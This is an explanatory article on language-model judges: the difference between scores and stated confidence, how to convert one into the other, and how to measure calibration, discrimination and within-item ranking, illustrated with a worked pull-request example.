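# Stated confidence and scalar scores from language-model judges: calibration, AUROC and within-item pairwise accuracy

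## What a language-model judge reports and how its numbers are used

A language-model judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that people use to assess work such as an answer to a question or a change to a program. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". People use it mostly because it scales. Human raters can apply subtle criteria, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, which helps little when a good answer can take many forms. A language model can follow a rubric written in ordinary prose. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that evaluators can move it to a new task by changing the rubric.

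A language-model judge often returns a number, either alone or with a verdict. The number may be a score, such as 0.8 for how fit a code change is, or a stated confidence, such as 90% that the judge's verdict is right. How good the number needs to be, and in what respect, depends on how the evaluator uses it. A judge can reliably score strong work above weak work while writing 0.9 where 0.6 would be right. Another judge's numbers can be right on average but not help an evaluator tell which of two drafts is better.

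### What an evaluator can ask for

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges of programming tasks, represents judging as J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q), where p is the task, r is the response or responses being judged, q is the instruction to act as a judge, and ⊕ joins them into one prompt. The output J is the judgment, and q largely determines what kind of judgment it is.

The simplest output to request from a judge is a verdict, a category such as "accept" or "reject", sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option. A grade rates the work on a short scale. For example, a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks the judge to write an analysis and then give an integer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A score is the number the judge gives for the positive label, such as "accept", typically from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. A higher score means the work is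 more fit to accept. Stated confidence is the judge's estimate of how likely its own verdict is to be right. A prompt in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) asks the judge to pick the better of two answers and then rate from 0 to 100 how likely that pick is to be correct. The score can be low while the confidence is high, as when a judge is very confident that the work is bad.

An evaluator can also show the judge two candidates at once and ask which is better, with or without the option of a tie. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) call a judge that evaluates a single response absolute and one that compares two responses relative. Both judges take a prompt and return a written evaluation with a number. The absolute judge's number is a score for the response, while the relative judge's is 1 if it prefers the first response and 0 if it prefers the second. *RealMath-Eval*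 (2026), which tests judges on students' mathematical solutions, associates comparisons with collecting preference data, and single scores with grading and other tasks that need an absolute level. A comparison doesn't give an absolute level, because the better of two candidates may still be bad.

Commercial tools offer similar options. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders* include one that assigns a category, which counts as a pass or a fail, and one that assigns a number from 0 to 1. The scoring tool in OpenAI's *Graders*, a product line that OpenAI is now retiring, uses a range set by the evaluator and has a pass threshold. It clips numbers outside the range and converts any non-numeric reply from the judge to 0, so on a scale from 0 to 1 such a reply gets the same score as the lowest rating.

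A finer scale adds less resolution than its number of values suggests. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges assess the same 15,406 chatbot responses in five formats. On the scale from 0 to 100, each judge used at most 37 of the 101 values, and most of those were multiples of five. The judges also used these values unevenly, so the scale was equivalent to about 7 to 12 equally used levels, compared with 3 or 4 for a scale from 1 to 5.

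### Two ways to get the number

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program then picks one, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the most probable, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the token "all" has a probability of 0.44 after the text "So long and thanks for". The book also shows how to get an answer without generating any text. To classify the sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan", one gives the model the beginning of a statement about that sentiment and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

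An evaluator can ask a judge for a number in the prompt and read it from the reply, which gives a verbalised number, or compute a score from the token probabilities at the point where the verdict comes. Suppose the question is whether a code change is fit to accept, and the model puts 0.72 on "yes", 0.18 on "no" and 0.10 on other tokens. Dividing 0.72 by 0.72 + 0.18 gives a score of 0.80. If the same judge instead writes "0.8", it generates that text because it is a likely continuation of the prompt. Nothing in the procedure forces the written number to match the computed one.

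*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives an illustration in which a judge grades two short stories from 1 to 5. The most probable grade is 5 for both, so the written grades tie. But the mean grade, which weights each possible grade by its token probability, is 3.84 for one and 3.31 for the other.

An evaluator can read the distribution only if the provider exposes it, and providers do not always do so. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which a user of the GPT-5 series can expect (log probabilities are token probabilities on a logarithmic scale). Without log probabilities, the evaluator has only what the model writes. By contrast, JEV, the commercial judge that Li and colleagues studied, returns a probability for every allowed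 label and no text. The generative judges in the same study, including OpenAI's GPT-6, had to write out their probabilities.

### A running example

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base, which the maintainers of that code review and then either merge or turn down. Suppose a contributor opens one that adds a function to an open-source library. The first version works but duplicates code that the library already has. The second removes the duplication but lacks documentation. The third adds the documentation, and the maintainers merge it. A judge looks at each version separately, without access to the review discussion, and returns the following (the numbers are invented):

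| Version | Verdict | Score | Stated confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | merge-ready | 0.70 | 0.75 | not accepted |
| 2 | merge-ready | 0.80 | 0.85 | not accepted |
| 3 | merge-ready | 0.80 | 0.90 | accepted |

The pull request is the item, its three versions are the candidates, and the label is the reference outcome that an evaluator checks the judge against. The example simplifies the benchmark in *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which draws on the history of Mathlib, a large library of machine-checked mathematics. As in that benchmark, each version has its own label, so versions 1 and 2 count as not accepted even though the pull request was eventually merged.

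Acceptance is a convenient label, but it depends on more than quality. Maintainers may close a pull request because its author has disappeared or because no reviewer has time, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge for their own data. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, cites a 2014 analysis of 659,501 pull requests in which authors' earlier dealings with a project and their social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than the presence of tests did. It also cites work on 1,210 merged bug fixes which found that being merged is a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards. A judge that matched these labels perfectly would be predicting what maintainers do. In other settings the label comes from human annotators, an answer key or another model. Gondara and colleagues checked their judges against scores from GPT-4, so they write of "agreement"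 rather than "accuracy".

### Three uses of a score

The most demanding use of the score is as a probability in a decision. Suppose a maintainer is considering merging version 3 without a full review, which saves one hour if the version is fine and leads to nine hours of repairs if it is not. If the judge's score of 0.80 is taken as the probability that the version is fine, the expected gain is 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.0 hours, so the maintainer should do the review. But if 95% of the versions this judge scores at 0.80 are fine, the expected gain is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5 hours, and the maintainer should skip it. The decision does not depend on how version 3 ranks against other versions. It depends on calibration, meaning that about 80% of the cases with a score of 0.80 should turn out positive.

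A second use compares the number with a threshold. A project might accept versions that score 0.75 or more, reject those below 0.40, and send the rest to a person. This rule would send version 1 to a person, correctly accept version 3, and wrongly accept version 2. Real tools apply such rules to smaller decisions. Anthropic's *Code Review*, a plugin for reviewing pull requests, gives each problem it finds a confidence from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that reach 80. Anthropic's larger review service, described in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, checks and ranks the bugs it finds but leaves the approval of pull requests to people.

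The uncertain cases can also go to a stronger judge. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was high enough and sent the other cases to GPT-6. On 1,610 response pairs, this method sent 31% of cases to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge that searches the web when its uncertainty is above a threshold, then abstains and flags the case for human review if the search has not helped. The study left out the flagged cases and did not carry out the human review. The threshold is meant to keep the error rate among the remaining verdicts below a limit the user chooses, with high probability.

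Li and colleagues fitted their threshold on labelled cases. A simpler rule is to take the judge's confidence at face value, so that someone who wants 85% agreement with human raters accepts every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.85. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports a test of this rule with GPT-4 as the judge, and the rule missed the target in every run on two of the four datasets. Fitting also has limits, because the usual methods assume that disagreement with humans falls as confidence rises. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) finds that this assumption breaks down as the judge has to choose among more candidates. Setting a threshold requires a dependable estimate of the error rate among the cases that meet it, which can come from calibration or from labelled cases of the same kind.

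The third use is ranking, where only the order of the scores counts, so halving every score would change nothing. Scores can rank a queue of unrelated cases. For example, Mathlib has roughly 300 pull requests waiting for review and a median wait of around two weeks, according to the project roadmap that Xie and colleagues cite. Maintainers could look first at those with the highest scores. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) recommends this sort of use for models that predict acceptance from what is visible at submission. Their predictions were good enough to help maintainers set priorities but too weak for automatic decisions. Ranking a queue requires discrimination across items, meaning that acceptable work mostly scores above unacceptable work from other pull requests.

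Scores can also be used to rank candidates for one item, as when someone generates several versions of a change and keeps the best. This requires the better candidate to score higher than the others for the same item, and a judge can be decent at ordering a queue without managing it. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a GPT-5 judge on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four responses each. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over all responses, but at 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the top-scored response captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect pick would have brought over a random one. Most of the variation in both scores and labels lay between prompts, so the judge could look good overall by tracking which prompts tended to get good responses, which doesn't help to choose among responses to the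 same prompt.

Ties cause much of the error when scores are used to choose between responses. In the running example, versions 2 and 3 both score 0.80, so anyone who picks by score has to choose between them at random, and half the time will pick the version that the maintainers did not accept. Landesberg's judge gave equal scores in about two thirds of the comparisons between similar responses. In the experiment by Gondara and colleagues, responses tied for the top score on 77 to 78% of prompts when the judge could only accept or reject, and still tied on 40 to 47% when it used a scale from 0 to 100.

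## A score for the label and a confidence in the verdict

The score and the stated confidence in the running example are both numbers between 0 and 1, but they refer to different events. Let x be the material the judge sees. Let Y be the label, coded 1 for accepted and 0 for not accepted, and let V be the verdict, coded the same way. If both numbers are probabilities, then

score: s = P(Y = 1 | x)

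stated confidence: c = P(Y = V | x, V)

The definition of the score does not mention the verdict, whereas the confidence has no meaning without one.

Research on human judgment has long used both kinds of question. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, illustrate them by asking whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. In the "full-range" method, a person gives a probability from 0 to 1 that an alternative fixed in advance is correct. In the "half-range" method, the person first picks the more likely alternative and then gives a probability from 0.5 to 1 that this choice is correct. A judge's score corresponds to the full-range answer, and its stated confidence corresponds to the half-range answer.

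A judge can be well calibrated on one of these numbers and poorly calibrated on the other. Suppose a judge gives half of all changes a score of 0.8, and maintainers accept 70% of these. It gives the other half 0.2, and maintainers accept 10%. Both scores are too high by 0.1. Now suppose it calls the first half merge-ready and the second half not merge-ready, always with a confidence of 0.8. Its verdicts are right 70% of the time in the first half and 90% in the second, so its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its stated confidence. This judge is too optimistic about acceptance but not overconfident in its verdicts overall. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports the more general result, from joint work with Liberman, that calibration measured for one designated outcome, such as rain, and calibration measured over all outcomes and their complements capture different characteristics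 of a person's judgment.

### Converting confidence into a score

Suppose the judge calls change A merge-ready with a confidence of 0.6 and change B not merge-ready with a confidence of 0.9. Sorting by confidence puts B first, although the judge favours A and is nearly sure that B should not go in. For a two-way verdict, the remedy is a simple conversion:

- if the verdict is positive, use c
- if the verdict is negative, use 1 − c

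The rule works because a negative verdict is right exactly when the label is negative, so a confidence of 0.9 in "not merge-ready" is a confidence of 0.1 in "merge-ready". A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.1, which is the right order. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a similar scale for people. Participants chose one of two verdicts on a moral dilemma and then one of four confidence levels. The study compares this to a single eight-level scale on which confidence decreases towards the middle.

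Without the conversion, every confident and correct rejection counts against the judge on a metric such as AUROC, which measures how well scores rank positive cases above negative ones. The raw confidence is still the right number for deciding which verdicts to trust and which to send to a person.

The rule needs exactly two possible labels. If a change can be accepted, sent back or rejected, a confidence of 0.9 in "rejected" leaves 0.1 for the other two outcomes together, and the reply doesn't give the split between them. An evaluator can instead ask for a probability for every label and require that they sum to 1. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), earlier work found that this made stated probabilities more accurate on several datasets but made one small model's probabilities worse on olympiad mathematics.

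When a judge returns both numbers, the conversion also provides a check, since the converted confidence should equal the score. In the running example, all three verdicts are "merge-ready", so the converted confidences are 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90, but the scores are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.80. This mismatch affects the ranking, because versions 2 and 3 tie on the score but version 3 has the higher converted confidence. The evaluator should decide which number to use before looking at the labels, because trying both and reporting the better result would make the judge look better than it is.

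### Cases the rule does not settle

The rule gives no value for **an "uncertain" verdict with a confidence of 0.8**, because the label is either positive or negative and "uncertain" never matches it. The judge may mean that the evidence very probably does not settle the question, in which case a score near 0.5 would be fair. The 0.8 may instead describe a leaning that the judge did not name, or "uncertain" may be a mild objection. In the Mathlib experiment, Xie and colleagues found that the model Qwen3-8B answered "uncertain" in 48.7% of cases when it had the fullest context. In 83.0% of those answers it marked the documentation as a concern or a blocker, which looks more like a reservation about the work than a judgment that both labels are equally likely.

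If there is a separate score, the evaluator can use it and check on labelled cases how often the "uncertain" ones are positive. If there isn't, the evaluator can enter 0.5, ask again with only two verdicts allowed, or leave the case out and report how many are missing. Leaving cases out is risky when judges abstain at different rates. In the same experiment another model almost never answered "uncertain", so leaving these cases out would mean comparing the two models on different cases.

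A judge can also give a firm verdict on an unclear case. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that judges underuse verdicts that favour neither side, such as "conflicting", even when their instructions allow them. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained models to express doubt through either a marker for uncertainty or a stated confidence, and found that the two arise differently inside the model. So an evaluator shouldn't assume that "uncertain" means the same as a confidence near 0.5.

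A judge can consistently return a positive verdict with a score of 0.4. If merging a good change saves two hours and merging a bad one loses one hour, the expected gain at a probability of 0.4 is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.2 hours, so "merge" is the better decision even though the change will probably turn out bad. Language models do change their verdicts in response to stakes. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5 and two other models simple two-way classification tasks. In some runs, the prompt described one of the answers as high-risk, and all three models shifted their choices in the direction the risk called for.

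The 0.4 could also be a grade, meaning mediocre but good enough. Or the score may contradict the verdict, for instance because the judge wrote the probability of rejection. To find out, the evaluator can sort the cases by score and see where the verdicts change. If nearly everything above 0.35 is positive and nearly everything below is negative, the judge is applying a lower threshold. If about 40% of the cases scored 0.4 also turn out to be positive, the score works as a probability too. If positive and negative verdicts are mixed along the whole scale, the two fields conflict, and the evaluator can check both against the labels to see which is right more often.

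In a two-way choice, a confidence of 0.3 taken literally means that the other verdict is more likely to be right. This can happen when the verdict reflects stakes, or when the judge finds a problem after writing the verdict. But if the bottom of the scale means "no confidence at all", as it does in the prompts in *Rescaling confidence* (2026), 0 could describe a pure guess, which is right half the time when there are two options. The conversion would then turn a confidence c into 0.5 + c/2 for a positive verdict and 0.5 − c/2 for a negative one, so "merge-ready" at 0.3 would become 0.65 instead of 0.30.

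If all confidences are above 0.5, both formulas put the cases in the same order, and the choice between them affects only calibration. The order can also change when some confidences are below 0.5. For example, the first formula gives 0.30 for "merge-ready" at confidence 0.3 and 0.40 for "not merge-ready" at confidence 0.6, while the second gives 0.65 and 0.20.

The evaluator can check how often low-confidence verdicts are right. About half would fit the guessing scale, and clearly less than half would fit the literal reading. On one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, two of the three models were right less than half the time at the lowest of five confidence levels. But they used that level in under 2% of trials, so an evaluator with a few hundred cases may have almost none to check. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls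 of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled three models' answers to mathematics questions and found fewer than 5% of stated confidences below 0.5, even though these were open questions, where a low confidence makes sense.

### What a score refers to

So far the score has been a probability, but prompts often don't say so. The output format in MathlibPR, for example, specifies the score only as a number in a field called "p_merge_ready". A 0.7 in such a field has at least three possible readings:

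- **Probability of an event:** maintainers accept about 70% of changes like this one.
- **Degree of quality:** the change deserves something like 7 out of 10.
- **Position in an order:** the change is better than those at 0.6 and worse than those at 0.8, and the size of the gaps means nothing.

The name of the field may influence which kind of number the judge writes. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) changed only the names of output fields and found that this could substantially change models' accuracy on mathematics problems. The effect varied by model and task, and the study did not test scores.

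Evaluators also confuse the readings. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) prompts a judge to rate how well an answer matches the reference answer, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counts the answer as correct if its score exceeds 0.5. The paper calls these scores probabilities, although the judge was prompted for a degree of match.

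Even the word "probability" doesn't specify the event. A judge might estimate how likely maintainers are to accept this version as it stands, or how likely they are to eventually merge the pull request. In the running example, maintainers did not accept version 1 as it stood, but they did eventually merge the pull request. A judge estimating the chance of an eventual merge would give early versions higher numbers, which would look overconfident against labels that record whether each version was accepted as it stood.

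There is a good argument that only a probability can be calibrated. Calibration compares numbers with frequencies, and a grade of 0.7 does not imply any frequency. If a judge measures quality perfectly and maintainers accept every change with a quality above 0.6, they will accept every change the judge scores at 0.7 and none that it scores at 0.5. The judge's scores and ranking are both perfect, but a calibration measure would report large errors at both values. A position in a ranking is even less comparable with a frequency.

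With enough labelled cases, an evaluator can recalibrate a judge's scores by mapping each one to the frequency of acceptance observed at that score. For example, 0.7 might become close to 1, and 0.5 close to 0. I think this produces a probability whatever the judge originally meant by its scores, but that probability comes from the judge and the labelled data together, and it holds only while the judge keeps using its scale in the same way.

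*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that changing the score format shifted the level of the ratings but largely preserved their order. A mapping fitted under one format could therefore fail under another.

The order of the scores may also be unreliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had judges score answers one at a time and also compare them head to head. In the direct comparisons, judges often did not prefer the answer they had scored higher. The study attributes this to a poorly calibrated internal scale of quality.

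### Verdict first or number first

A language model generates each field from the text so far, so the order of the fields can matter, and for stated confidence it changes what the number means. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, given only the question, from the probability that a particular answer is correct, given the question, the reasoning and the answer.

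The conversion rule needs a confidence in the verdict. Suppose maintainers accept a change, and the judge would call it merge-ready in eight runs out of ten. Before it writes a verdict, its chance of being right is 0.8. If the judge states that number in every run, the rule would turn it into 0.2 in the two runs that end in "not merge-ready", even though the judge saw the same material each time.

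Confidence also tends to be more informative when a model states it after the answer rather than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on 1,800 samples per subject area. Confidence stated afterwards was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones in nearly all settings. The gains were mostly modest and largest in mathematics. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Just after the answer, a model's internal activity carries much more information about the confidence it will state than it does just before the answer. Both studies tested models that answer questions, but a judge's verdict is also an answer, so the findings plausibly apply to judges.

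Unlike the confidence, the score is defined without reference to the verdict, so its value should not depend on which comes first, though in practice it may. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 rated several qualities of a summary in one reply. Its ratings for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters, and the study attributes much of this to anchoring on the earlier rating. Similarly, a verdict could bias a later score towards agreeing with it, and a score given first could determine the verdict.

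The published experiments on field order mostly move the explanation, and their results conflict:

| Study | What came first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM as a Scorer* (2024) | reasons or score | one GPT-4 version gave a mean score of 5.34 with reasons first and 3.26 with the score first |
| *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) | analysis or rating | analysis first did better on 85% of the evaluation metrics |
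| *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) | explanation or score | score first agreed more closely with human annotators |
| *SAS-Bench* (2025) | step scores or overall score | overall scores were inflated or biased when step scores came first |

No published experiment appears to swap the order of the verdict and the number while leaving everything else alone. The order may have little effect on a judge that reasons at length before it fills in any field. *Cherry-pick Override* notes that such a judge has already decided in its prose, and the verdict field only copies that decision. An evaluator can test this by running the same labelled cases in both orders, in separate sessions, and comparing the scores. Until then, it is safest to put the confidence after the verdict and to use the same order for every candidate, since a difference as large as the one in *LLM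 as a Scorer* would exceed most real differences between two versions of a pull request.

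## Calibration: whether stated probabilities match frequencies

A judge is calibrated if, at every score it gives, the share of positive cases equals that score:

P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s, for every s

For stated confidence, a correct verdict counts as the positive label, so about 90% of verdicts with a confidence of 0.90 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so one rejected change with a score of 0.95 does not show that a judge is badly calibrated. Even with perfect calibration, about one in twenty changes with that score would be rejected.

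Suppose a judge scores twenty code changes. It gives ten of them 0.95, and maintainers accept seven. It gives the other ten 0.70, and maintainers accept six. The base rate of acceptance is 13 out of 20, or 65%.

A reliability diagram shows how far such scores are from the frequencies. For each group of cases with similar scores, it plots the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share of positive cases on the vertical axis. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. This judge's points, (0.95, 0.70) and (0.70, 0.60), lie below it, so both scores are too high. The diagram is more useful if it also shows the size of each group. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) does this by drawing darker bars for groups with more predictions.

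Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. The evaluator sorts the cases into bins by score and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − s̄_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, ȳ_b is the share of positive cases in the bin, and s̄_b is its mean score. With one bin for each score, the example gives:

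ECE = 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.95| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.70| = 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.175

Some studies use the name ECE for other formulas. Tian and colleagues average the squared gaps, which would give 0.036 here. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) takes the square root of that average, which would give 0.190. ECE values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula.

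ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a signed gap, the mean stated probability minus the share of positive outcomes. In the example, the gap is 0.825 − 0.65 = +0.175, and the plus sign means the scores are too high on average. The signed gap is the same size as the ECE here only because both groups err in the same direction.

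If maintainers accept 65% of changes, a judge that gives every change a score of 0.65 has an ECE of 0, but its scores don't help anyone decide which change to look at first. Wang and colleagues saw a less extreme version of this when they trained a model with a reward for calibrated confidence. Its ECE fell, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

### The Brier score and honest reporting

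The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (s_i − y_i)²

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. In the example, each accepted change with a score of 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and each rejected one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. At a score of 0.70, an accepted change adds 0.09 and a rejected one adds 0.49. The total is 5.225, and dividing by 20 gives about 0.261. This is worse than the result for the judge that always gives 0.65, which is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, and worse than the 0.25 for a judge that always gives 0.50.

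The Brier score rewards honest reporting because the best expected result comes from giving the true probability. If a change has probability p of acceptance and the judge gives it a score of s, the expected Brier score is:

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

The judge does not affect the first term, p(1 − p). *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that the second term, (s − p)², is zero only when s = p, so an error of 0.1 in either direction adds 0.01. If p is 0.70, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for s = 0.70, 0.2725 for s = 0.95, and 0.30 for s = 1.

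The difference between score and outcome must be squared for honest scores to minimize the expected penalty. With the absolute difference, the expected penalty at p = 0.70 would be 0.42 for a score of 0.70 but only 0.30 for a score of 1, so a judge could lower its expected penalty by exaggerating. ECE doesn't reward honesty either, because a judge that has detailed information about each change can still get an ECE of 0 by always giving the base rate. These incentives matter when someone trains a judge on the metric or uses it to choose between judges.

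### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives a formula, which it credits to Murphy (1973), that separates them:

Brier = Σ (n_b / N)(s̄_b − ȳ_b)² − Σ (n_b / N)(ȳ_b − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term measures calibration and is zero when every group's score matches its frequency. The second term, resolution, measures how far the groups' acceptance rates lie from the base rate ȳ. This is the term that reflects discrimination, and higher resolution lowers the Brier score. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the base rate. The formula is exact when all cases in a group have the same score.

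In the example, the calibration term is 0.5 × 0.25² + 0.5 × 0.10² = 0.03625. The acceptance rates of 0.70 and 0.60 are each 0.05 from the base rate, so resolution is only 0.0025. Uncertainty is 0.2275, and 0.03625 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.26125. Here is how other judges would do on the same twenty changes:

| Judge | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.70, as in the example | 0.175 | 0.03625 | 0.0025 | 0.26125 |
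| same groups, scored 0.70 and 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.2250 |
| always 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 |
| 0.60 for every accepted change, 0.40 for every other | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.2275 | 0.1600 |

The last judge has the worst ECE and the best Brier score because it separates the two classes perfectly but is very underconfident. A low Brier score therefore does not prove good calibration, and Hoessly lists the belief that it does as a misconception.

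ffrench-Constant and colleagues nevertheless treat a lower Brier score as better calibration. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each and compared the results with a baseline of 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. But a model that gets half the questions right and always states 50% is also perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0.25, which is worse than the guesser. For stated confidence, the base rate is the model's own accuracy, so the uncertainty term differs from model to model. A perfectly calibrated model can't have an expected Brier score above 0.25, so the 0.367 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does point to miscalibration. A score between 0.1875 and 0.25 may not.

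This problem doesn't arise when several judges score the same cases for the same label, because the uncertainty term is then the same for all of them. Any difference in their Brier scores comes from calibration and resolution.

### Why calibration depends on the base rate

A judge can be calibrated on one dataset and miscalibrated on another, even if each change's score stays the same, because the share of merge-ready changes can differ. The full benchmark that Xie and colleagues built from Mathlib's history contains 15,895 pull request versions, of which 11,409 (71.8%) are merge-ready. Coding agents are expensive to run, so the researchers tested them on a balanced subset of 500 merge-ready versions and 500 that were not merge-ready.

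Suppose a judge is calibrated on the full benchmark, so that 80% of the versions it scores at 0.80 are merge-ready. To find the matching figure for the balanced subset, it helps to use odds, meaning p / (1 − p). Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds given the evidence = odds from the base rate × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among merge-ready versions than among the others. The correction takes four steps:

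1. A probability of 0.80 is odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.
2. A base rate of 71.8% is odds of 0.718 / 0.282 ≈ 2.55.
3. The likelihood ratio behind the score is therefore 4 / 2.55 ≈ 1.57.
4. In the balanced subset the base-rate odds are 1, so the new odds are 1.57, and the probability is 1.57 / 2.57 ≈ 0.61.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 versions with a score of 0.80, 800 are merge-ready and 200 are not. The balanced subset keeps about 4.4% of merge-ready versions and 11.1% of the others, leaving about 35 merge-ready versions and 22 others. The merge-ready share is then 35 out of 57, or about 61%.

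On the balanced subset, this judge would look overconfident, although only the mix of cases has changed. The code is the same in both settings, so the judge's scores should not change unless the prompt states the base rate. An evaluator who reports calibration should therefore also report the base rate of the test data. The correction doesn't change how the scores rank the cases.

A change in the base rate can also make an existing error look larger or smaller. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out that the error stays the same size when measured in log odds but changes size when measured in probability.

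Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.95 on the full benchmark when the correct value is 0.80, a gap of 0.15. Correcting both values for the balanced subset gives 0.88 and 0.61, a gap of 0.27.

The four steps above and the derivation in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) assume that only the class proportions change, not the distribution of cases within each class. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker state the same condition for their general version of the correction in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. A subset drawn at random within each label meets this condition, but data from a different project may not. If that project's rejected changes mostly contain obvious errors, a score of 0.80 is stronger evidence of quality there than it was in Mathlib.

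Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested the correction on language-model judges in both situations. When they artificially lowered the share of positive cases and kept the evidence within each class fixed, correcting with the known class ratio reduced the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.173. They then moved judges between real tasks, such as mathematics, summarisation and code, and estimated the new base rate from unlabelled scores. Here the correction raised the Brier score by 0.023 on average, with an uncertainty interval that included zero, and made it worse in 49% of the transfers.

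A judge that is calibrated on one task can also be miscalibrated on another with the same base rate. Afrin and Shihab construct an example in which a judge scores half the cases 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and the base rate is 50% on both tasks. On the first task, 25% of the low-scored cases and 75% of the high-scored ones are positive, so the calibration error is 0. On the second, these percentages are reversed and the error is 0.5.

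### Weaknesses of ECE

ECE depends on how the scores are binned. Suppose a judge gives ten changes a score of 0.81 and maintainers accept all ten, then gives ten others 0.89 and maintainers accept seven. With the common choice of ten equally wide bins, all twenty changes fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. Their mean score is 0.85 and maintainers accept 17 of the 20, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each score, the ECE is 0.19. The single bin also hides that the judge gives higher scores to the group with the lower acceptance rate.

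*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that, with unlimited data, binning never raises the measured calibration error. It also shows that a model can have a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. In the paper's test on an image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

Bin edges also matter when a judge writes round numbers. A score of exactly 0.80 may share a bin with 0.75 or with 0.85, depending on which edge the software includes. Because such judges use few distinct values, an evaluator can often give each value its own bin, which avoids both problems if there are enough cases at each value.

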